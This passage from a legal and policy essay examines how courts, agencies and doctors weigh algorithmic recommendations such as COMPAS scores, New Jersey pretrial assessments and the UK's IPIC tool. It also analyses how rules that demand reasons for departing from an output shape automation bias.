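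The prosecution nevertheless urged the judge to use the COMPAS risk scores in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half.

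Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that the judge did not know whether it compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy, he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and COMPAS took his sex into account.

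The court rejected all three arguments. According to the full judgment (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reproduced on FindLaw), Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, but Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that accompanied the score. The court thought distinguishing between men and women made the tool more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

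The argument about individual sentencing had more effect. COMPAS identifies groups with high rates of reoffending, and a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10 per cent of cases. The court accepted that letting the score determine a sentence would raise due process problems, so it limited how judges may use the score.

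A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors "independently support" the sentence.

The report that contains the score must set out these limits in writing, along with five warnings:

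- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
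- Its makers developed it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings should help with one condition of deliberation, knowing what the output means and where it fails. But they contain no numbers, so a judge who reads that "some studies" raise questions about race cannot tell whether to treat a defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. Experimenters have since tested whether the warnings change anyone's judgment.

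The court upheld Loomis's sentence. It concluded that the judge had given the COMPAS score "little or no weight", mainly because the judge had said at a hearing held after Loomis complained that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

### What a list of other factors can prove

The limits are hard to reconcile. A judge may use the score to help assess whether a defendant can live safely in the community, but not to decide whether to send them to prison. Yet a defendant judged unable to live safely in the community usually goes to prison. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes an expert, Slobogin, who doubted that judges could follow the instructions. He said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid incarceration.

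A judge can comply with the duty to explain even when the score changed the sentence. Suppose an offence and a criminal record would justify anything from three to seven years. The judge is inclined to give four, sees a high score and gives six. The judge can truthfully say that the offence and the record independently support six years, even though the score added two. The duty tests only whether the other factors were enough to justify the sentence. A list of those factors can't show whether the score decided the case, because that depends on what the judge would have done without it.

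The judge in *Loomis* directly addressed whether the disputed material affected the sentence, but the answer is weak evidence. A judge defending a sentence has an interest in saying that the material made no difference, and may not know whether it did. The US Supreme Court refused to accept this kind of explanation from an official in *Overton Park*.

It's also unclear what purpose the score served. The judge described using it to corroborate a view formed on other grounds. The score mattered if a low one would have prompted the judge to look at the file again. But if the sentence would have been the same whatever COMPAS produced, the judge did not deliberate about the output at all. Wisconsin's test therefore favours judges who see the score but disregard it.

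Williams lists *Loomis* among cases in which a person seems to have followed an algorithm's suggestion without further consideration. The Wisconsin court found nearly the opposite. The transcript fits the court's reading better, since the judge also discussed the crime and Loomis's history, but it cannot show how much the score affected the decision.

Two justices wrote separately about the weight of the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a rule that a judge could satisfy just by changing the wording of a decision. Justice Shirley Abrahamson made a better proposal, which was to require judges to address the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. A judge would then have to explain why this score was informative about this defendant, which is much harder to do with a stock paragraph about the seriousness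 of the crime. She also complained that the justices got few answers when they asked both sides how COMPAS worked, after the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The duty that the majority did impose still has some value, because it rules out a sentence based only on a score and gives the defendant stated facts to contest. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Other judges could easily conclude that it is safer to leave the score out of their reasons, whatever part it played in the decision.

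### Officials who always follow the tool

The rule against fettering discretion, an older doctrine of administrative law in the United Kingdom and Australia, concerns officials' habits. An official to whom the law gives a choice must stay willing to exercise it in each case. They may have a policy but may not apply it blindly.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25 each, and the company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry may have such a policy as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

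Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies the doctrine to software in *AI and Public Law* (2025). He worries that officials with discretionary powers will come to rely "unthinkingly" on an algorithm's result, and suggests that the doctrine may confine AI to helping them, for instance by flagging cases for a closer look. Some people will also have relevant circumstances that the algorithm was not trained to handle, and the official must not refuse to consider those circumstances. The employer's letter in the benefits file is an example. A caseworker who suspends every claim that scores 7, and won't read letters, has fettered their discretion even if the score is usually right.

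A related rule forbids officials to hand their decision to somebody else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Sales notes that officials may lawfully take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. An official who lets software settle every case would seem to hand over the decision in the same way.

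A record of always agreeing with the software is not enough to prove fettering. The caseworker may have read all 200 files with an open mind and found every recommendation sound. Written guidance saying "suspend at 7 without exception" would be much better evidence, but a sensible office won't put that in writing. Williams reports that English courts accepted tools for allocating disability support partly because councils used them as "only a starting point". An office can put that phrase in its guidance whatever its staff actually do.

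The doctrine is also less strict than it first appears. The English cases Williams describes vary, and some allowed officials to apply a policy fairly automatically. Williams fears that efficient software will push decision-makers towards this approach. Sales sees judges increasingly accepting that applying a policy consistently is good administration, as long as exceptions remain possible. Consistency is one of software's main advantages, so an office could present its caseworkers' steady agreement with the score as good administration.

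Proof is probably the bigger obstacle. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) finds very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over the past ten years, and says that claimants will find it "virtually impossible" to disprove a public body's claim that a person exercised meaningful oversight. The paper is about Article 22 of the GDPR, but someone alleging fettering has much the same difficulty, because they know about only one suspension and a habit of following the output would only show up across hundreds.

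American law has no direct equivalent of Australia's consideration requirement. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, quotes the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng on this point and adds that US courts emphasize explanation where Australian courts emphasize consideration. An American agency must "articulate a satisfactory explanation" that connects the facts to its choice. If it does, a court has little reason to ask whether the official had an open mind.

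Part of the reason is that US agencies may settle recurring questions by general rule. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the Social Security Administration to use a grid of age, education, work experience and physical ability to determine whether disability claimants could find work, even though the statute entitled them to individual hearings. An official who follows a validly adopted grid is applying the law and has no discretion left to fetter. A fraud score that an office bought would not have that protection, but the claimant would still have to challenge the explanation or the procedure. The closest American equivalent of the doctrine may be the due process right to an individual sentence, on which Loomis relied.

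### Laws that give AI a supporting role

Some recent laws try to set how much weight AI outputs may carry in whole professions and branches of government. Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is the most sweeping. Its rule for the courts, as translated in *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026), reserves to the judge all decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Galetta and D'Ancona read it as allowing courts to use AI only to organise their services, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administrative tasks. A COMPAS score would be hard to fit into that list, because predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is part of assessing the case.

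The rule for public administration is looser. Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the competent official remains responsible, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, finds a similar principle in Italian case law, under which a human official must always adopt the final measure, with or without digital help. Under Italy's AI law, professionals may also use AI only in an auxiliary role and must tell their clients about it, according to Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025).

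"Support" can mean that the output may only back up a conclusion that also rests on other grounds, as with the face match in Detroit, or that it helps a person who then decides, however heavily they lean on it. The Italian provisions for administration seem to use the second meaning, since they specify who decides and who is responsible but set no maximum weight. An Italian caseworker who agreed with every fraud score would still be the one deciding. The official text in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025) also provides that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which makes it harder to read a stricter limit into the general wording.

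China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in a December 2022 opinion. Under that opinion, AI may not replace judges, its results may serve only as a reference, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. Judges and other users may also decline AI assistance.

Other accounts suggest that Chinese judges have less freedom than this. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult AI on every case and give written reasons if they rejected its recommendation. Such a duty would give the recommendation considerable weight. But the report is hard to reconcile with the December opinion, which lets judges decline assistance and is the better guide to the formal position. Chinese judges must also respond in their judgments when a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, but that separate duty does not cover AI recommendations.

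In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. The recommendation was formally only advice, since the judge or magistrate could impose a different sentence. But a COMPAS risk score covers one consideration, which the judge still has to combine with the gravity of the offence and everything else. A recommendation of ten months already combines them and gives the judge a specific figure to accept or adjust. The label "reference only" is therefore likely to limit the influence of a recommended sentence less than that of a risk score.

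### Doctors between the advice and the standard of care

Italy's law also covers medicine, where AI may support diagnosis and treatment but the decision is "always left to medical professionals", in Galetta and D'Ancona's translation. Unlike most caseworkers, doctors can be sued for negligence by patients who suffer harm. The weight they can safely give an output therefore depends heavily on how a court would judge their choice.

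In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, advised that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the AI's advice should document why and be prepared to defend the choice if the patient comes to harm. The guidance therefore expects reasons in both cases, though the doctor who departs has more to write down. In Britain, the General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

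In negligence law, the standard is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. In England, under the *Bolam* case of 1957, doctors generally have a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported their choice, although a court may reject an opinion that has no logical basis. Neither test mentions AI, so an output has no special legal status and matters mainly for how it relates to ordinary medical practice.

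In a 2019 article, Price, Gerke and Cohen examined doctors' potential liability for using AI. If the software recommends a much higher dose of a cancer drug than usual, and the doctor follows it and the patient is harmed, the doctor risks liability for departing from standard care. Standard care is a defence if the doctor gives the usual dose, even when the higher one would have saved the patient. The safest policy for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which is roughly how the judge in *Loomis* described using COMPAS. This protects the doctor but gives up most of the benefit when the software is right and current practice is wrong.

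This could change as AI improves. If competent doctors routinely consult a system because it catches things they miss, ignoring it may become negligent. The law would then move from allowing doctors to consider the output towards requiring them to, without any legislature deciding on the change.

Jurors may not follow legal doctrine, so researchers have asked people to act as jurors in hypothetical cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received AI advice about a drug dose and the patient came to harm. They varied whether the advice was standard and whether the doctor accepted it. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability compared with rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. These results suggest that giving a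 non-standard dose on AI advice carries less liability risk for the doctor than Price and colleagues' analysis implies.

Radiologists have a more worrying incentive, because the same mistake can look worse if they overruled a correct AI warning. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 participants judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if AI had flagged it, compared with 50 per cent if AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent.

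A radiologist who knows this has a reason to go along with a flag they believe is false, because the patient would undergo the extra scan or biopsy, while the radiologist could be sued over a missed bleed. This is likely to produce strong automation bias, and a duty to document disagreement could add to it by creating a record for the patient's lawyer to use.

These experiments have limits. Participants read short scenarios, without hearing rival experts or arguing with other jurors. They also judged only cases that had ended badly, so the radiologist got no credit for the false alarms they had rightly dismissed. Most real claims settle, but settlements depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do, and doctors may practise defensively without waiting for a verdict. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were less inclined to blame the radiologist for overruling the AI when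 they learned how often its flags were wrong, a kind of number the *Loomis* warnings leave out.

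## Rules that demand reasons from those who depart from the output

A departure rule requires people to give reasons only when they depart from an output, as when a radiologist must document disagreeing with the AI. Governments used such rules long before AI was a concern, mainly to make officials treat similar cases alike.

### Parole by chart

One of the oldest examples comes from the United States Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could leave prison before the end of their sentences. Congress authorised parole in 1910, but the board published no rules on how it decided until 1973, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania in *Geraghty v. United States Parole Com'n* (1982). In October 1972, the board had started a pilot project at five institutions. In *Battle v. Norton* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut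 listed a requirement to tell prisoners the reasons for a parole decision among the project's "generally constructive changes".

The guidelines were a chart with the severity of the offence on one axis and the prisoner's prospects on parole, in four categories, on the other. Staff worked out the prospects from a Salient Factor Score, a points total based on nine items such as earlier convictions. The researchers who built the score looked for facts that predicted success on parole, then left out some of these as ethically doubtful, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction. For each combination of severity and prospects, the chart gave a range of months to serve, assuming good behaviour in prison.

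If the chart gave 20 to 26 months, the board could release the prisoner after 18 months or hold them for 36, but it had to write a specific explanation. Congress put this rule into statute in 1976. The Parole Commission, which replaced the board, could depart from the guidelines only for "good cause", which *Money v. US Parole Commission* defines as a substantial reason. It also had to give the prisoner written reasons and a summary of the information supporting them.

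A panel had to explain much less when it stayed inside the guideline range. In *Brach v. Nelson* (1979), the federal court in Connecticut accepted a short notice that a decision outside the guidelines was not warranted. A prisoner with an unusual history could therefore get a lawful notice from a panel that had never considered whether the history mattered.

The parole rule is still easier to defend than many of its successors. The board had written and published the guidelines itself, so they were a policy about how long people should serve as well as a prediction. The rule also required reasons for departures in both directions, so the board owed an explanation to prisoners it held longer than the chart suggested, who needed one most.

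Michigan's parole board works under similar guidelines, which sort prisoners into groups with a high, average or low probability of parole. The board may refuse parole to someone with a high probability, or grant it to someone with a low one, only for "substantial and compelling reasons" that it states in writing. In 2018 the legislature limited the reasons for refusing prisoners in the high group to a fixed list, which includes a pending felony charge.

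There is little evidence on how well the board complies. The legislature replaced an open standard with a list, which suggests that it thought refusals had become too easy. Prosecutors and victims can appeal when the board grants parole, but prisoners lost the right to appeal a refusal in 1999. The board may therefore have to defend weak reasons in court for releasing a low-scoring prisoner, but probably not for keeping a high-scoring one.

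### New Jersey's written explanation

New Jersey largely replaced cash bail in January 2017 with a system in which judges either release defendants, usually with conditions, or detain them until trial. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' section *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022) requires court staff to assess each jailed defendant's risk and recommend what to do, in time for a judge to decide within 48 hours.

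Software first uses nine factors, including the defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates, to give two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It can also add a warning flag for violence. A set of rules called the Decision Making Framework then combines the scores with the current charge to recommend release, release under some level of monitoring, or no release. Some charges lead to a recommendation against release whatever the scores are.

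The judge must consider the recommendation but need not follow it. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation must explain why in the document that authorises the release.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017) shows what happens when that explanation is missing. Prosecutors had charged C.W., who was 20, with attempting to sexually assault a child who lived nearby. The software rated his risk very low, scoring him 1 for missing court and 2 for new crime. But the recommendation was against release or, failing that, for home detention with electronic monitoring. The trial judge released him on roughly those fallback conditions.

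The scores left out C.W.'s juvenile record, which included an attempted sexual assault, two probation violations and a three-year sentence of confinement. They also left out his placement in the highest-risk tier of the state's sex offender scheme, which he was appealing. The judge mentioned both facts briefly at the hearing without explaining why they made no difference.

When the state appealed, the Appellate Division ordered the judge to supply the missing written reasons. Two days later the judge sent a statement that again cited the low scores and did not mention the recommendation. The court then sent the case back for reconsideration. It suspected that the wording had misled the judge into thinking detention and strict release were equally recommended, and the state's judiciary had by then dropped that format. C.W.'s lawyers and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the framework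 recommends detention more or less automatically for anyone facing such a charge. The court replied that a judge must explain a departure even from an automatic recommendation.

The judge in *C.W.* departed from the recommendation, perhaps because he or she trusted the software's scores. The Appellate Division could not tell how much weight the scores had carried. It found them uninformative, partly because C.W. could hardly have missed a court date while in custody. A departure is therefore weak evidence that the decision-maker thought independently of the software, especially when the software produces several outputs and one can serve as a reason to reject another.

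A separate provision makes New Jersey's rule less one-sided by requiring written reasons from any judge who detains a defendant. In a case like C.W.'s, the judge must therefore give written reasons whether they follow the recommendation or depart from it. A judge can avoid writing reasons by agreeing with a recommendation to release. But a court rule used to let judges treat a recommendation to detain as sufficient evidence for detention, so a judge who followed one could cite it as the reason.

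In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, where the statute already presumes detention. In a companion case, Hassan Travis had the lowest possible score on both scales and no criminal record, but the framework recommended against releasing him because the charge was first-degree robbery. The court rewrote the rule and let some people already in jail ask for a new hearing if a judge had relied solely on such a recommendation.

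In the case of Jonathan Mercedes, the trial judge refused to follow two recommendations against release and explained why. The second assessment gave Mercedes the maximum score for new crime, partly because the software counted charges from a shooting as already pending when police arrested him with heroin. The judge "look[ed] behind the numbers" and discounted this. The Supreme Court agreed that the charges did not count as pending under the tool's definition. But it sent the case back because the judge had treated two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounted the evidence too readily.

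This is about the best a departure rule can do. Because the judge explained the departure, a higher court could keep the good reason and reject the bad ones. If the judge had agreed with the recommendation, the mistake in the score might have gone unnoticed.

In 2017 courts heard 14,016 motions for detention and granted 57.4 per cent of them, but these published totals don't show what the framework had recommended in each case, so it's hard to tell how often judges depart from it. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence from 372 observed hearings on supervised release in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked for something other than the recommended monitoring in 16 per cent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. In 39 per cent of hearings, the researchers saw at least one sign of a reduced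 review, such as a judge not openly telling the defendant the risk scores. A hurried hearing doesn't prove that the decision was careless, but the rule on departures does nothing to prevent hurried hearings when the judge agrees with the recommendation.

### IPIC

The UK Home Office has a purer departure rule in its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, which picks out people who may be subject to immigration enforcement and recommends a next step. The Home Office first piloted IPIC in 2016. The tool applies fixed "business rules" to government records and, unlike most of what people now call AI, does not learn from data.

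Most public information about the tool comes from documents that the campaign group Privacy International and others obtained through freedom of information requests. The training guides cover preparing people for removal from the UK, failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, tracing people who have lost contact, and moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting. Other rules identify cases to share with other government agencies. The tool uses records of nationality, health, criminal convictions, family or other associations, and barriers to removal. The Home Office redacted many of the exact recommendations, arguing that migrants could use them to game the system.

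According to Privacy International (2025), a caseworker who opens the recommendation sees tabs with information about the person, including their family status and vulnerability. For some uses, the guides also tell the caseworker to check the main case databases. The caseworker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or, for most uses, puts it on hold.

Accepting the tool's recommendation requires no explanation. A caseworker who clicks "reject" must choose an answer from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". The Home Office redacted every option except "reason not listed". The caseworker can write more in an optional box, but a single selection from the menu is enough. In some versions the caseworker must also update other systems so that the tool does not recommend the same action again.

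The time limits differ too. For several uses, caseworkers have five days to change an acceptance to a rejection but 20 days to change a rejection to an acceptance.

Privacy International calls these features "design nudges". In *Automating the hostile environment*, it asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them is so much less work than rejecting them.

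The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's reply. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information.) According to the Home Office, IPIC only makes recommendations, staff decide, and the department encourages them to reject any action they think inappropriate. There are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Accepting a recommendation also does not carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework systems.

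That last point has some force. For digital reporting, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation has to set the person up on the system, which probably takes longer than choosing from a menu, so rejecting might sometimes be less work overall. But setting up digital reporting does not require the caseworker to think about whether the recommendation was right, and the Home Office asks only those who reject to account for their view. Even without targets for acceptance, staff may also be under pressure to get through a certain number of cases. IPIC can generate reports on what staff do with its recommendations, so the department could give a more useful answer by publishing acceptance rates for each use, with a check on how many rejections and acceptances were sound.

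On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommended whether people should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so weak that some decisions may be fully automated. According to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law.

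The ICO accepted in the 2024 notice that IPIC does not make automated decisions. But that notice was about withholding documents, and the ICO said that Privacy International's arguments on data protection were mostly a separate matter. In February 2026, Privacy International reported in *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* that it had still not heard what the ICO had decided.

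### What the extra work does to a decision

A little arithmetic shows why a small amount of paperwork could matter. Go back to the benefits caseworker who has a fraud score of 7 and a letter from an employer. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, given everything the caseworker has read. Compared with following the output, a correct departure gains 20 points, because an honest claimant keeps the money. A wrong departure loses 10, because the office pays a fraudulent claim. The expected gain from departing is

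20*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 10.

This is positive when *p* is above 1/3. The caseworker does not need to think the output is probably wrong, because a wrongful suspension does more harm than a wrongful payment.

Suppose that only caseworkers who depart from the output must write reasons, and that writing them takes effort equal to 5 points. The expected gain from departing falls to 30*p* − 15, so departing is worthwhile only when *p* is above 1/2. If following the output also takes 5 points of effort, the two amounts cancel out.

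| Who must give reasons | Expected gain from departing | Departure pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30*p* − 10 | 1/3 |
| Only those who depart | 30*p* − 15 | 1/2 |
| Everybody | 30*p* − 10 | 1/3 |

If the caseworker reads the letter and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the score is wrong, departing is worth 2 points on average, but minus 3 under the departure rule, so the caseworker suspends the payment.

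The model rests on the generous assumption that caseworkers care about the claimant's gains and losses as much as about their own time. If they give those gains and losses only a tenth of that weight, a correct departure gains them 2 points and a wrong one loses them 1. Five points of paperwork would then deter every departure, even when they are certain the output is wrong. One point of paperwork would raise the threshold for departing to 2/3.

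The rule also gives caseworkers less reason to open the file. Suppose that 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and that reading the file reveals which. Without the rule, reading gains an average of 4 points per case, since one case in five yields a correct departure worth 20 points. With the rule, each of those departures is worth 15 points, and the average gain falls to 3. A caseworker for whom the effort of reading is equivalent to 3.5 points would therefore read the files without the rule but not with it. In that case, a rule meant to encourage thought would produce weak automation bias.

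Demanding reasons from everybody fixes this in theory. But the burdens cancel out only if reasons for following take as much effort as reasons for departing. If pasting in "high risk score, recommendation accepted" takes the caseworker 1 point, while a departure still takes 5, the threshold is about 47 per cent, nearly as high as under the one-sided rule.

### Typing in a better answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that the screen attributed to an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make. Workers had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

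The researchers used the first three tables for a different test and counted only the last seven, of which four had wrong figures. Workers who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. As expected, they let more wrong figures through, but they also changed fewer figures that were right. In the raw comparison, their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent. In a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics and time spent, there was no difference in accuracy.

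The paper's abstract correctly stresses that the extra step made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A manager who cared only about total accuracy would still have no reason to remove the step, but a benefits office might well have one. Both kinds of mistake reduce total accuracy equally, whereas in the caseworker's example a missed error is twice as bad as a needless correction.

Effort also may not have been the whole explanation. To enter a better figure, a worker had to find one in the table, and some who suspected a mistake may have looked again and realised that the original was right. If so, the requirement had some of the effect that people hope written reasons will have.

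The experiment tested added effort and did not ask anyone for written legal reasons. Typing a number is quicker than justifying a decision to release a defendant, and nobody could use the number against the worker later. The tables also had answers that an expert could check. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers, but only 31 per cent of wrong figures when spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Legal and medical decisions probably have more in common with the task that required understanding the rules.

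A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, and neither did showing workers three right or three wrong suggestions at the start. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity. An office that wants to know how a departure rule will affect its staff may therefore need to know how much they already trust the software.

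### Reasons for overriding a hospital alert

Hospitals have far more experience with such rules. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. Many systems require the doctor to pick or type a reason before going ahead, but not before cancelling the order.

Doctors constantly override these alerts, so the extra step does not always discourage departures. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The arithmetic can explain this too. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, and if *p* is 0.9, departing is still worth 12 points after subtracting 5 for paperwork. The burden of clicking on a reason is probably much smaller than 5 points.

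A high override rate doesn't show that the overrides are appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers in outpatient care overrode about 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged that about 53 per cent were also appropriate. The share was 92 per cent for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent for alerts about patients' kidney function. A hospital that demanded a longer reason for every override would waste time on allergy alerts but might prevent some harm with kidney alerts.

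The recorded reasons can be of little use. In a 2007 study of hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Grizzle and colleagues analysed 291,890 overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but 53 per cent of the responses amounted to "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20 per cent as useful to a pharmacist checking the order.

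These figures imply that at most 47 per cent of the entries for serious alerts could have recorded the doctor's true reason, and the real share may be lower. A doctor who writes "patient being monitored" may intend to order blood tests and then forget, or may have picked the first plausible phrase. Someone would have to compare each entry with the patient's chart to find out.

All of this evidence is old and comes from simple alerts that fire whenever a rule matches. If a system raised fewer false alarms, doctors would have less reason to treat the box as a nuisance, but a careless override would be more dangerous.

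### Why keep a departure rule?

The obvious defence of these rules is that some departures ought to be deterred. The caseworker discussed earlier departed at random from ten recommendations, two of which were wrong. The two correct departures gained 20 points each and the other eight lost 10 each, for a net loss of 40 points. A rule that deterred the caseworker from departing would have been an improvement, even if nobody ever read the reasons.

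The argument for the rule is stronger if people misjudge their own abilities. If a caseworker judges *p* well and gives full weight to the claimant's interests, the rule stops only departures where *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, each of which would have gained at most 5 points. But an overconfident caseworker may believe that *p* is 45 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, and stopping that departure saves an average of 4 points. If the software is much better than its users and they don't realise it, the rule can do a lot of good and little harm. Field studies of bail judges suggest that many overrides make decisions worse.

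One-sided demands for reasons can also work well outside software. In an American trial, asking doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics, but not withholding them, reduced inappropriate prescribing. The designers knew in advance which mistake doctors were making too often, and required reasons for the choice that could lead to it.

An office that buys a fraud score may not know this. The case for deterring departures is weakest when people see relevant facts that the software does not, as with C.W.'s juvenile record or the employer's letter. They are then most likely to have a good reason to depart, but may also have the most to explain. A sensible rule would make such reasons easy to give, perhaps by letting the caseworker attach the letter and add a sentence about it.

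Departure rules also produce data, and according to IPIC's training materials, the reasons for rejection help to identify faults in the business rules or the data. If an office flags 10,000 claims a month and caseworkers depart from a tenth of the recommendations, a small team can read the 1,000 explanations and notice, say, that many concern people with irregular earnings. Reading explanations for all 10,000 claims would be much harder, and 9,000 of them would probably only express agreement with the recommendation.

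But those records contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed. In the earlier example, the better caseworker found ten of the 20 wrong recommendations among 100 claims. The explanations would cover only those ten, so engineers might fix the obvious faults and conclude that the tool was now fine. The harder it is to depart from the output, the fewer mistakes the records will contain. IPIC's menu is quick to use, which helps, but an engineer would learn very little from "reason not listed" with an empty text box.

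An office could keep most of the saving and still learn about missed errors by asking for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where caseworkers follow the output and having a second person check those files. In this example, that would add 900 explanations a month. It would hardly change the incentive, though. If caseworkers learned of the request only after deciding, the burden of giving reasons would average half a point for following and remain 5 points for departing, so the threshold would fall only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

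## What the written reasons must say

An office that asks for reasons from caseworkers who follow the score, as well as from those who depart from it, still has to decide what counts as an answer. "High risk score, recommendation accepted" is a reason of sorts. A complete statement would have six layers:

- The result. The office has suspended the payment.
- The output. The software scored the claim 7 out of 10, which counts as a recommendation to suspend.
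- The data behind the output. These are the facts about the claimant that the software used, especially the ones that raised the score.
- The output's relevance. The office explains why a 7 helps to show whatever the law requires before it may suspend.
- The other evidence. In this case, that means the bank statements and the employer's letter.
- The conflicts. The office explains why the score outweighed the employer's letter.

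A simple program can fill in the result, the output and the data. The rest depends on somebody knowing the law and the file.

### Two letters to one claimant

Suppose the law allows a suspension when the office has reasonable grounds to suspect undeclared income. The office could send this:

> We have suspended your payment. Our assessment shows that your claim carries a high risk of fraud (score: 7 out of 10).

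Or it could send this:

> We have suspended your payment from 1 March while we investigate. Our software gave your claim a fraud risk score of 7 out of 10, and our guidance recommends suspension at 7 or above. The facts that raised the score most were that your earnings vary from month to month and that you received €1,800 on 14 January. We may suspend a payment if we have reasonable grounds to suspect undeclared income. The score gave us a reason to check your bank statements, but it does not prove that you had undeclared income. The €1,800 does not appear in the earnings you declared. We have read your employer's letter, which explains the money as back pay. We do not yet accept this explanation, because the letter gives no amount and the deposit is three times your usual monthly pay.

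A claimant who gets the short letter can insist on their own honesty or complain that the reasons are inadequate. If the complaint succeeds, they may get only a better letter.

The long letter gives them much more to respond to. They can show that the software had the wrong amount, or argue that irregular earnings are normal in their trade and no sign of fraud, or that one odd deposit is too little for reasonable suspicion. The easiest reply is to send a payslip showing €1,800 of back pay. This requires no knowledge of the software, but nobody who had read only the short letter would know to send it.

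### The EU's general duty

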